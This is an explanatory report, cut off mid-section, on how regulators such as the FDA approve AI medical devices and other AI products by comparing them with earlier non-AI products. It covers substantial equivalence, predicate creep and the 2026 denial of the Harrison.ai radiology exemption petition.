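# Approving AI Products by Comparison with Older Non-AI Products

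## What approval by comparison is, and why learned behaviour is hard to compare

Approval by comparison means allowing a product onto the market because it resembles an earlier product, meets standards written for earlier products, or changes an approved product only within limits. In the United States, most medical devices that need review before sale reach the market this way, overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A similar approach applies to new cars, overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and to modified aircraft, overseen by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

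Products that contain artificial intelligence now reach the market by the same routes, mainly because those routes already existed. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, describe this as path dependence, in which earlier choices make it hard to change course even where a better course exists. Regulators therefore treat a self-driving car as a car and a diagnostic program as a medical device, each under rules written for earlier non-AI products. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market, 96% of them by comparison with an earlier device.

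### The shared reasoning

The clearest official statement of this reasoning is a European Union railway regulation (2013), which sets out how a company that changes part of the rail system may show that a risk is acceptable. The company may follow recognised codes of practice, estimate the risk directly, or compare the system with a similar one already in service, which the regulation calls a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still be good enough to be approved today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and run under similar operating and environmental conditions. If it meets these conditions, the risks it covers count as acceptable, and the company does not have to estimate them further. Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe.

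Stripped of railways, the argument runs:

1. The old product is acceptably safe.
2. The new product is like the old one in certain respects.
3. Those respects settle whether a product of this kind is safe.
4. So the new product is acceptably safe.

A track record supports premise 1, and the maker can document premise 2. The argument depends most on premise 3, which people are least likely to write down.

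Philosophers call this an argument from analogy, and they are wary of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the conclusion of such an argument does not generally follow with certainty, and nobody has formulated an acceptable set of rules for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones. Counting similarities is not enough, because some have no bearing on the conclusion. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

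Mary Hesse, whose work on analogy in science the entry discusses, proposed two conditions that help here. The shared features should be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and no essential feature of the old case should be known to be missing from the new one. According to the entry, the causal condition is too strict for science in general, since a strong statistical link sometimes supports a good analogy. It is sensible for safety approval, though, because a regulator who infers safety from shared features needs those features to be the ones that made the old product safe.

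That connection is unusually strong in toxicology's version of the argument, "read-across", which predicts the effects of a poorly studied chemical from data on similar ones. In *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) explain that read-across works because a substance's molecular structure encodes its properties, metabolism and harmful effects. Even so, they warn against relying on a numerical index of structural similarity, and ask for evidence that the substances also act by similar mechanisms. They add that read-across may not be acceptable in place of toxicity data that existing rules require.

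### What comparison saves, and when it is sound

The advantage of approval by comparison is that nobody has to prove the same thing twice. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the FDA's version with an example. One firm adds a new feature to a familiar device and shows by laboratory and animal tests that the feature does no harm. When a competitor arrives with its own variant, the FDA can ask for data on the difference between the two variants instead of reviewing the whole idea again. Shapiro compares the process to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. He also notes that about 98% of the devices that needed review before sale came through by comparison, and that full independent review of all of them was never practical.

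The railway regulation similarly lets a company that relies on a reference system limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference system is relevant and identifying where the new system deviates from it. This saves work, but a new hazard comes to light only if somebody recognises the deviation that causes it.

The method is sound when the old product has a real record, the maker can list the differences, and people understand how each difference could affect safety. For example, using a new alloy in a leg brace can change its strength, its resistance to fatigue and its effect on the skin, all of which engineers know how to measure. The method becomes unreliable when the list of differences is wrong, which can happen even without AI. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where a failure to appreciate how new versions differed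 from old ones was disastrous for patients.

### Three forms of the comparison

For medical devices the comparison is explicit. A maker seeking 510(k) clearance names an earlier device, the predicate, and shows "substantial equivalence" to it. The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) calls this standard comparative, unlike premarket approval, which is for the highest-risk devices and requires a maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. In a 510(k) review the agency relies in part on its own earlier finding about the predicate, and it asks for more evidence as the differences that could affect safety grow.

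In aviation, the maker's own approved design serves as the predicate. The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and a maker that later changes the design starts from that approval. The changed product rule determines which safety requirements the altered aircraft must meet.

The law holds new cars to minimum levels of performance, set by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), rather than comparing them with older cars. To be sold, a vehicle must comply with these standards, and a manufacturer exercising reasonable care must certify that it does (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. *Steering Towards Safety* (2023), a law journal article, contrasts this system with the FAA's approval before sale and notes that NHTSA may buy certified vehicles on the market and test them.

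The standards still work much like a similarity test, because their writers had vehicles with human drivers in mind and regulated what could go wrong with them. A car that meets the standards matches earlier cars in the respects that the standards cover, and everyone then relies on premise 3, that those respects are the ones that matter.

Brakes show the problem. NHTSA has proposed to drop the manual brake pedal requirement, but keep the stopping-distance rules, for vehicles that will only ever be driven by an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task. A stopping-distance test measures how the brakes perform once they are applied. That was reasonable for a vehicle standard when a human driver decided whether to brake, since vehicle standards never covered the driver. In an ADS vehicle, the product makes that decision, and the test doesn't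 measure whether it will brake for a pedestrian.

### Learned behaviour

Learned behaviour is what a product does because of patterns a model took from training data, rather than rules its makers wrote. A programmer writing a conventional program to find tumours in scans might have it mark any spot above a certain brightness and within a certain range of shapes. Another engineer can read that rule, disagree with it, and work out which tumours it will miss.

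The developer of a learned reader instead collects thousands of scans on which doctors have marked the tumours, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output matches the doctors' marks. Nobody writes the rule for recognising a tumour. The developer can specify the task and a target accuracy, but has no complete written specification of how the model gets from the scan to the answer.

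Learned models are hard to compare by description, which is the simplest kind of comparison. According to the FDA's guidance, makers typically show basic similarities between devices with descriptive information, such as specifications, materials and technology. This information doesn't show what a model has learned to do. Kim points out that a model's architecture, the general plan of its internal connections, does little to determine its function. The same type of network has been used to recognise speech, sort neutrino collisions and read images. Training is also sensitive to the order of the data, so two models with the same architecture and training data can end up different, even though they would look identical on a specification sheet.

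It is also hard to find out what a finished model is responding to. Kim cites DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found in 2021 that AI models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. Such a model can score well as long as its shortcuts still correlate with the disease.

Performance then depends on how closely the inputs met in use resemble those in training. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues, all FDA staff, explain that if a developer randomly splits scans from a single hospital into a training set and a test set, the test understates how much results will vary elsewhere, because both sets share the hospital's equipment and habits. They advise testing on patients from different sites, or at least from a different period. Models that never change after release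 also present a difficulty that a leg brace does not. As the patients change, they note, it becomes hard to be sure that the model is still safe and effective.

The contrast is not absolute. A rule-based program can also fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and some older products used AI. Petrick and colleagues note that in 1995 the FDA approved a cervical smear slide reader that contained neural networks. Kim's conclusion that substantial equivalence is "fundamentally incompatible" with machine learning goes further than his argument. He accepts that people can evaluate a trained model's function, though not by inspecting its mechanism. The comparison therefore has to rely on performance tests rather than descriptions, and much depends on how those tests are scored.

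### Two image readers with the same average

An invented example shows how a performance test can go wrong. A learned reader is to replace an old rule-based reader that finds 88% of the cases of a disease in every group of patients. The learned reader finds 92% of cases among the nine-tenths of patients scanned on the usual type of machine, but 52% among the tenth scanned on another type. Its average is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 52 = 88, the same as the old reader's, so it passes a comparison of averages.

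For 1,000 patients who have the disease, the results look like this:

| Cases found | Old reader | Learned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Usual machine (900 patients) | 792 | 828 |
| Other machine (100 patients) | 88 | 52 |
| All (1,000 patients) | 880 | 880 |

Both readers miss 120 people, but on the other machine the old reader misses 12 and the learned one misses 48. The two readers perform equally well overall only while the mix of machines stays the same. In a hospital where half the scans come from the other machine, the learned reader finds 72% of cases, and in one that has only the other machine it finds 52%. The old reader finds 88% in both. A test that included only the usual machine would be even more misleading, because the learned reader would score 92% and look like an improvement.

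Here premises 1 and 2 are true, because the old reader was acceptable and the new one matches it in purpose and average accuracy. But premise 3 fails, because average accuracy was enough to judge the old reader only because that reader performed equally well in every group. The learned reader does not, and the comparison did not check for differences between groups.

The fault would be easy to find if the tester knew where to look. Among 200 patients with the disease, about 20 would have had scans on the other machine, and the learned reader would find 10 or 11 of those 20 cases where the old one would find 17 or 18. Chance would very rarely produce so wide a gap. But the tester would need to have recorded which machine made each scan and sorted the results by machine. Petrick and colleagues recommend recording the maker and model of the imaging equipment, and including enough patients in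 each relevant subgroup. It is harder to know which subgroups are relevant. The weakness could as easily lie with a scanning protocol, or with some combination of age and equipment that nobody thought to tabulate, and the learned reader has no written rules to suggest where to look.

### The novelty test

Any route that relies on comparison needs a novelty test, a rule for when comparison is no longer good enough and the product must be assessed some other way. The FDA's test is whether new technology raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness" from those the predicate raised. The idea is as old as the FDA's route. In 1976 the House committee behind the device law wrote that regulators should read equivalence narrowly where safety required it, and more loosely where differences had no bearing on safety. The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* later quoted that passage.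 For aircraft, the changed product rule serves as the novelty test. It is not clear that cars have one, because the law makes no comparison that a vehicle could fail by being too new.

Whether a learned product can use a comparison route depends on whether learned behaviour triggers that route's novelty test. A regulator can ask of both image readers whether they find the disease, but only of the learned one which machines produced the scans it learned from. A regulator who regards that second question as a detail will allow the comparison and may accept the equal averages. One who regards it as a different question of safety will send the learned reader to another route, where its maker has to show, without relying on the older reader's record, that it works.

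## How the FDA clears an AI medical device against an earlier device

Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976, when it gave the FDA broad power over medical devices. According to MedTech Intelligence's *The 510(k) Pathway in 2026*, substantial equivalence began as a way to manage the devices already on sale. A company whose new product closely matched one of them could sell it on similar terms, and so did not face a harder test than its established competitors. The route is named after section 510(k) of the device law, which requires a maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before putting a device on sale.

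The oldest predicates therefore had a history of use, but the FDA had never found most of them to be safe. The lack of safety findings mattered in the Supreme Court case *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker had failed, and she blamed its lead, the wire that connects it to the heart. The manufacturer, Medtronic, argued that federal regulation of the device barred her from suing under state law. The Court disagreed, partly because the FDA had cleared the lead under 510(k), a process concerned with equivalence more than safety. The justices noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k), compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval (PMA).

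The FDA had cleared that lead in 1982. In 1990 Congress wrote the substantial equivalence standard into the statute, and a device with different technology must now be as safe and effective as one legally on sale. In a 2011 report requested by the FDA, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, largely because many of the predicates had never been assessed for either. The committee did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe, but it advised replacing the route with a new system covering devices before and after sale. The FDA kept the route, and its 2014 guidance maintains that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision.

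### Device classes and the ways out of class III

The law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. For class I, general controls such as registration and good manufacturing practice are usually enough. Class II devices also need special controls, which are specific to a type of device and can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices that sustain life, are very important to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, when too little is known to write adequate special controls. These devices typically need PMA. Most image-processing devices, with or without AI, are in class II, according to Petrick and colleagues.

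A new device is automatically placed in class III. It usually leaves that class by being found substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called its predicate, because the FDA then puts it in the predicate's class and under the same requirements. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can leave class III through De Novo classification, which a company can request directly or after the FDA has refused a 510(k). When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also writes a regulation for that type of device, so later devices of the same type can use the first as a predicate instead of going through De Novo.

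IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in April 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in adults without a doctor reading the image. An AI product authorised through De Novo can then serve as the predicate for a later one. In 2026 the FDA cleared TRIOS Dx, dental software that looks for decay and other problems in 3D scans of the mouth. Its predicate was an AI product that had come through De Novo, according to *April 2026* (2026), a monthly review by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

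De Novo lets the FDA write special controls with learned software in mind. For example, the regulation for software that helps doctors diagnose possible cancers (21 CFR 892.2060) requires a maker to show that the software improves doctors' performance. The test data must also include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to estimate how well the software works in each. In the invented example of the two image readers, a tester who followed that rule would have sorted the results by machine and found the weakness.

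Other AI devices fall under regulations that predate them. In the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the most common product code among entries dated March to September 2025 is QIH, for automated processing of radiology images. QIH falls under a general regulation for image management and processing (21 CFR 892.2050), whose special controls are voluntary standards for image formats and test patterns. The FDA can and does ask for performance data on these devices, but the regulation doesn't require results by subgroup.

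The best recent count of that list's entries by authorization route is in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a company that tracks AI devices. IntuitionLabs downloaded the list on 5 September 2026 and sorted the entries by submission number prefix.

| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA | 21 | 1.3% |
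| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

Each entry on the list is an authorisation, and one device can have several. An earlier academic count cited by IntuitionLabs found 736 distinct devices behind 1,016 authorisations, and Hyperfine's portable MRI scanner appears twice in May 2025 alone. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, or by the type of device, and can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. The proportions are lopsided enough that neither problem changes the overall conclusion much.

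### The decision, step by step

The FDA's reviewers work through a fixed series of questions. The flowchart, which DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart* reproduces, runs as follows:

1. **Is the predicate legally on the market?** It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has since moved out of class III, or one that came through 510(k) or De Novo. It cannot be a device that needs PMA. Without a legal predicate, the answer is "not substantially equivalent".
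2. **Do the two devices have the same intended use?** A new disease or group of patients does not always count as a new use. It does if the change could affect safety or effectiveness in ways that a comparison cannot adequately evaluate. A new intended use also means refusal.
3. **Do they have the same technological characteristics?** If so, the new device is substantially equivalent. If there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, the review goes on.
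4. **Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** This is the novelty test. Here "yes" is the answer that leads to refusal, and "no" takes the reviewer to the data.
5. **Are the test methods acceptable, and do the results show equivalence?** If either answer is "no", the FDA cannot clear the device on the evidence it has.

The consequences of a refusal depend on the reason for it. A device that fails on its predicate, its intended use or the novelty test stays in class III, and the maker has to seek PMA or, if the device is eligible, De Novo. More test results will not reverse that decision, although the FDA usually lets the maker respond to its concerns before deciding. When the evidence falls short, the FDA normally puts the submission on hold and asks for what is missing, typically more performance testing. If the evidence is still inadequate and the FDA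 refuses, the maker can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

Under the FDA's 1986 guidance, if an early look made it clear that a device's technology or intended use ruled out equivalence, reviewers would not examine its performance data. The agency still treats refusals for novelty separately from refusals for poor performance, and when it refuses a device for novelty, it typically does not mention performance problems in the letter. Reviewers therefore decide whether a device is too new to compare mostly from a description of it. This is awkward for a device built with machine learning, because the most informative facts about it are in the test results.

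### Using a non-AI device as the predicate

The predicate for an AI device does not have to use AI. In a January 2025 draft for companies, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA says that an AI-enabled device can be "substantially equivalent to a non-AI-enabled device with the same intended use", provided that it does not introduce different questions of safety and effectiveness and meets the other requirements.

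The FDA had still not finalized the draft in the autumn of 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the final version was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months, as was a first draft on generative AI, which the agency had opened for public discussion in August. The final version will not bind companies either, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations unless it cites a legal requirement. The legal rule for comparing an AI device with a non-AI predicate is substantial equivalence, the same standard that applies to a leg brace.

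A public 510(k) summary usually sets the new device beside its predicate in a table. For the invented readers of the previous section, it might look like this:

| | Predicate (old reader) | New device (learned reader) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Mark signs of a disease for a doctor to review | Same |
| Patients | Adults with suspected disease | Same |
| Input | Scans from either type of machine | Same |
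| Output | Marked regions on the scan | Same |
| Method | Written rules for brightness and shape | Neural network trained on doctors' marks |
| Cases found | 88% | 88% |

The first four rows match, as they would for almost any learned product designed to replace an older one. The method row records the change, but "neural network trained on doctors' marks" describes good and poor readers equally well. Only the last row could distinguish them, and its average doesn't show the learned reader's weakness on the second machine.

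A real submission contains much more than its table. The FDA warns that public summaries omit most of the information an application may include. The FDA reviewers of the invented reader might have seen results for each machine and asked about them, but a hospital with only the summary could not tell whether they had.

The result of the novelty test depends on how broadly a reviewer frames the question. The FDA's 2014 guidance treats a question as different when it did not apply to the predicate and points to a significant concern about safety or effectiveness. Whether the device finds the disease is a question that applies to both the old reader and the new one. Whether it has learned to rely on something that merely accompanies the disease in its training scans is harder to classify, since the old reader followed written rules. One reviewer could reasonably call that a different question.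 Another could answer that any reader may reach a correct result by relying on the wrong features, and that testing on scans from other hospitals addresses the problem in both cases.

The second answer is reasonable only if the testing is good enough. If the FDA applied the narrower framing consistently, practically every learned device would fail a comparison with a non-AI predicate, and the draft would make no sense. The FDA's position therefore assumes that performance data can answer questions about learned behaviour, and that those questions need not be treated as new.

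It is hard to know how often companies compare an AI device with a non-AI predicate, because the count by route doesn't distinguish AI predicates from non-AI ones. The product codes give some indication. GE's Sonic DL, which uses deep learning to speed up MRI scans, appears on the FDA's list under LNH, the ordinary code for MRI systems, as do whole scanners from Siemens, Philips and Canon. The FDA sees these products as MRI equipment with a new component. Their predicates may well be earlier scanners with AI, but the chain of predicates eventually leads back to a scanner without it.

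### What the FDA tests

For many AI submissions, FDA reviewers consider more than the software's description. They also examine the model and its data, how the software performs by itself, and how doctors perform when they use it.

Petrick and colleagues want a model to be described in engineering detail, including its inputs, network layers, training process, and any steps that alter images before or after the model processes them. This helps reviewers decide how to test the device and whether it is likely to work on other equipment. Reviewers cannot tell from the description what the model has learned, but they can spot flawed methods, such as splitting one patient's images between the training and test sets. Images of the same patient resemble each other, so the model would be tested partly on what it had already seen in training.

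To measure what the FDA calls standalone performance, a company runs the software by itself on cases whose correct answers are known and counts what it gets right and wrong. This mostly takes computing, so the company can use many cases, but establishing the correct answers is often hard. When a disease is rare, the company may add extra patients who have it.

Such enrichment is legitimate, but it can confuse people who read the results. Suppose the software flags 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a test with 500 patients of each kind, it flags 450 diseased patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 people at a screening clinic where only 1% have the disease, the same software flags 9 of the 10 diseased people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

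This works because adding diseased patients changes only how common the disease is. Petrick and colleagues caution that other differences between the test group and real patients, such as too few scans from one type of machine, can make the reported results wrong.

If a doctor has to interpret the output, the FDA generally also requires a reader study. Several doctors read the same cases with and without the software, and the company compares their accuracy. Using many doctors reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad reader. Reader studies can reveal problems that standalone tests miss, such as false alarms that lead doctors to doubt their own correct judgements. However, the main result is still an average across doctors and patients.

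The FDA's January 2025 draft would ask more of companies. According to IntuitionLabs, it suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be an appropriate benchmark for clinical validation, and advises that the data represent the device's intended patients. The draft also calls for evidence on whether a device benefits groups such as women and men, or older and younger patients, to a similar degree. If the makers of the invented reader had drawn test scans from three hospitals, they would have been more likely to include the second machine, but it would still have been a matter of chance unless they had set out to include it.

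Under a 1997 amendment known as the "least burdensome" provision, the FDA may ask only for the minimum information needed to decide whether devices with different technology are substantially equivalent, and companies may object to requests that go further. By law, this limit does not lower the standard itself. The FDA may therefore ask for separate results for each machine if it can explain why the machine could affect safety. An open-ended search for unsuspected weaknesses is harder to justify.

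### The Harrison.ai petition

A dispute in 2025 and 2026 showed how much the FDA relies on this testing. On 22 October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review. The four types cover software that detects findings (CADe), diagnoses them (CADx), does both, or moves urgent cases up the queue (CADt).

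The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the notice that opened the petition to public comment, lists the conditions for the exemption. A company would already need its own clearance, which would have to be for triage software if the new device was triage software, or for any one of the other three types if it was one of those. The company would also have to set up monitoring after sale, training and transparency measures. The American College of Radiology (ACR) explained in its comments that a company could supply only sites with training programmes for the device, and that users would have to be qualified to read the images without it.

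Software that finds tooth decay on dental X-rays, such as Better Diagnostics' Caries Assist, belongs to one of the three linked types, and software that diagnoses possible cancers belongs to another. Under the petition's published terms, a company that had cleared only the first could apparently have released the second without FDA review, subject to the special controls and the general limits on exemptions. The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days, which would have been around 20 April 2026.

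The FDA denied the petition to exempt radiology AI devices on 1 April. It had received more than 45 comments by then, most of them opposed to the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) agreed that the petition had identified real problems but thought the proposed remedy was inadequate and potentially harmful.

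Carey reported several of the FDA's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, an article for the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The agency argued that a past clearance does not prove that a company is proficient in the methods it used then, let alone in those its next device will need. The right experts, data and method of establishing the correct answer can differ between diseases. Detection software and diagnostic software also need different tests, because detection software searches a whole image, while diagnostic software scores a finding that a doctor has already picked out.

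The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice if the software went wrong. One of the FDA's criteria for exempting a device type is that users can readily detect changes affecting safety before they cause harm, or that such changes would not materially raise the risk. On a mammogram, a false alarm and a correct warning can look the same, and a doctor often needs a biopsy to learn whether a flagged spot is cancer. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the FDA concluded that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

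Its most striking evidence was the FDA's review of every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis over several years. The agency had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of the test methods or results, and many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion in its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA should reexamine its expectations.

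The figure doesn't settle the argument, because it covers only submissions under one code that the FDA later cleared, and the FDA may put a submission on hold for anything from a missing explanation to a serious flaw. Estimating how much harm the reviews prevented would also require knowing how often the FDA puts other devices on hold and how often the extra testing changed a product. The figure does show that the FDA looked at the testing of these devices and did not clear them just because they resembled earlier devices.

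Harrison.ai has a point that caution may deprive patients of useful software. It has clearances for 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, but says the kind of software it wants to bring to American hospitals checks for more than 100 at once. The company wants standalone tests to replace reader studies as the main evidence, arguing that doctors check what the software tells them, a claim the FDA had just rejected. It also notes that the FDA does not systematically track how often makers drop findings from a product during review, so nobody knows how much patients lose. The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, which let them agree on certain future changes in advance.

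### Where learned behaviour can escape examination

Even with this testing, a reviewer can miss a learned habit at some points in the five questions. One is intended use, because the reviewer compares what the makers claim for their devices. The invented reader's label covers both types of machine, as the old reader's did, so the two have the same intended use, however badly the invented reader does on one type.

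The question of whether two devices have the same technological characteristics is riskier when both use trained models. Few reviewers would overlook a switch from written rules to a trained network, but two trained networks can look alike on paper and behave differently. If the reviewer finds that the technology is the same, the flowchart leads directly to clearance. Special controls remove much of this risk for cancer-diagnosis software, because its makers must supply test results whatever the predicate. Device types without such controls depend more on the reviewer's judgement.

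If the question at the novelty test is framed broadly, the device moves on to testing, and finding any problem that a narrower question would have uncovered then depends on the data. Most of the examination therefore happens at the data stage, where the most important omissions can also occur. Reviewers can ask for results broken down by age, sex, hospital or scanner, but not by a feature that nobody recorded.

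The answers treated as correct in testing can also hide a fault. If the doctors who labeled the training scans tended to miss a faint early form of the disease, the model may learn to miss it too. If similar doctors label the test scans, the test will count those misses as correct. A biopsy or a later diagnosis would expose the error, which is one reason the FDA cares how a company determines the correct answers for each disease.

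Petrick and colleagues point out that standalone results also provide a benchmark for comparing AI devices, from the same maker or different ones, which can reduce the need for clinical testing in future submissions. Less testing is reasonable if the benchmark reflects the patients and equipment that the later device will be used with. But if the invented reader became the benchmark, a successor could match its 88%, share its weakness on the second machine, and still pass the comparison.

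## How small differences add up along a chain of cleared devices

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later one, and each new device has to match only the predicate its maker names, not the devices further back. After several generations, the newest device can be quite unlike the first, a problem critics call predicate creep. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, counted it among eight weaknesses in the FDA's review of devices. They worked for the consumer group Public Citizen and wanted stricter rules.

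A chain can go wrong even if every device in it does the same job, because each can do it slightly worse than the last. The job can also change from one device to the next.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a reviewer accepts a new image reader if the share of cases it finds is at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's. The original reader finds 90% of cases, and each later reader falls the full 2 points below its predicate.

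| Device | Cases found | Change from its predicate | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | n/a | n/a |
| Generation 1 | 88% | −2 | −2 |
| Generation 2 | 86% | −2 | −4 |
| Generation 3 | 84% | −2 | −6 |
| Generation 4 | 82% | −2 | −8 |
| Generation 5 | 80% | −2 | −10 |

Every device passes, but among 1,000 patients with the disease, the original reader misses 100 and the fifth generation misses 200. A reviewer who used the same allowance but compared each device with the original would have stopped the chain at generation 2.

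A 10-point fall is the worst case. If each new reader were equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than its predicate, only one chain in 32 would fall 10 points, and about one in five would fall by 6 or more. But makers don't change their products at random. A company may accept a few more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms or faster software, and under a fixed allowance the next company can make the same trade from a lower starting point.

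Small losses are also hard to detect. In a test with 300 diseased patients, a reader that truly finds 90% of cases will usually score between 88% and 92% by chance. So even a reviewer who allowed no loss could not reliably tell an 88% reader from a 90% one, and some drift would go undetected.

FDA reviewers consider false alarms, subgroups and reader studies as well as a margin like this. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) criticize predicate creep but accept that non-clinical testing, such as laboratory tests, controls small-scale creep in most cases. They are more worried about how little of the evidence is public. They cite an earlier study of the ancestry of surgical robots, which found clinical data for only 19 clearances (7.3%) and no supporting data for 73 (27.9%).

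### A drug test that led to a tumour test

When the devices' job changes along a chain, there is no single percentage to track. Hines and colleagues traced one example. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tests for illegal drugs. In 2005 it cleared the BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software as substantially equivalent to Remedi. BioPlex helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's results to a database of samples from people with those disorders.

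BioPlex then became the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which the FDA cleared in 2008. Doctors use that test when they have found a tumour but don't know where in the body it started. It measures gene activity in the tumour and compares the pattern with those of 15 common tumours.

According to Hines and colleagues, the comparison succeeded simply because the products all used a computer program to compare samples with a database. The similarity is real but has almost no bearing on whether the tumour test works. The test's accuracy depends on which tumours are in the database and how distinct their patterns are, neither of which can be judged from a drug test's record. Such a general description would also fit much machine-learning software, since a trained model relates new cases to the examples in its training data.

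The authors chose the case as an illustration rather than drawing it from a random sample of clearances. It is evidence that the route allowed a remote comparison, but it is not evidence that the tumour test gave wrong answers.

Chains can also merge, because a maker may cite several predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 distinct devices under 15 product codes, which are the FDA's labels for types of device. The oldest, from 1981, was an instrument for freezing tissue. They concluded that a company can make a large jump in complexity by combining features of several well-understood devices.

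Combining features from separate predicates is risky because the combination may behave differently from its parts. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three such features. The manufacturer, DePuy, sold it without a clinical trial because the features had seemed safe separately, and later had to recall it because it shed particles.

Tracing every technical change in a family of devices takes a long time, and the details are often not public. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest looking instead for links where the new device has a different product code from its predicate. A new code means the technology or the use may have changed enough to deserve a closer look, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

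### How many AI devices have a non-AI predicate

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) analysed the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains, especially in radiology. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI.

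Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis for 2024 in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA cleared 159 AI devices under 510(k) that year, and public summaries identified the main predicate for 155 of them. The researchers checked whether each predicate was on the FDA's list of AI devices.

The 155 devices used 141 different predicates, of which 50 (35%) were not on the list. Fourteen predicates, including three that were not on the list, served more than one device. Each of the 14 must have served exactly two, because 141 + 14 = 155. So 53 of the 155 devices, or about 34%, had a predicate that was not on the list.

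The true share of non-AI predicates is probably lower, since the list is incomplete and some of the 50 may contain AI. Still, the result is close to the 2019–2021 result. By 2024 makers had many more AI devices to choose from as predicates, but a substantial minority apparently still started from a product without AI.

Almarie and colleagues also found that 137 of the 141 predicates had reached the market through 510(k) and only four through De Novo. Almost all of these AI devices were therefore compared with a device that had itself entered the market by comparison with another.

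The predicates were also young. Half had been available for 2.2 years or less when the new device came out, and the median for AI predicates was 1.9 years. That leaves little time to learn how a product performs in use, especially if few hospitals bought it. At about 2.2 years each, the five generations in the invented example would take only 11 years.

These figures cover only single links between a device and its predicate. Almarie and colleagues did not trace the predicates' own predicates, so their study can't show how far any chain has moved from its starting point.

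### From wrist fractures to breast cancer

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicate chains of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images, all cleared under 510(k) by October 2023. Of these, 67 were triage devices (CADt), six detected findings (CADe), eight diagnosed them (CADx) and 17 did both (CADe/x). For each device, the researchers found the predicate's number in the public summary, looked up that predicate's summary, and repeated this until they reached the first device in the chain.

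All 25 CADx and CADe/x devices traced back to two products that the FDA had authorised through De Novo. QuantX helps doctors assess breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, made by Imagen Technologies, is designed to detect breaks near the wrist end of the radius, a forearm bone. According to its instructions, OsteoDetect is not designed to detect any other fracture.

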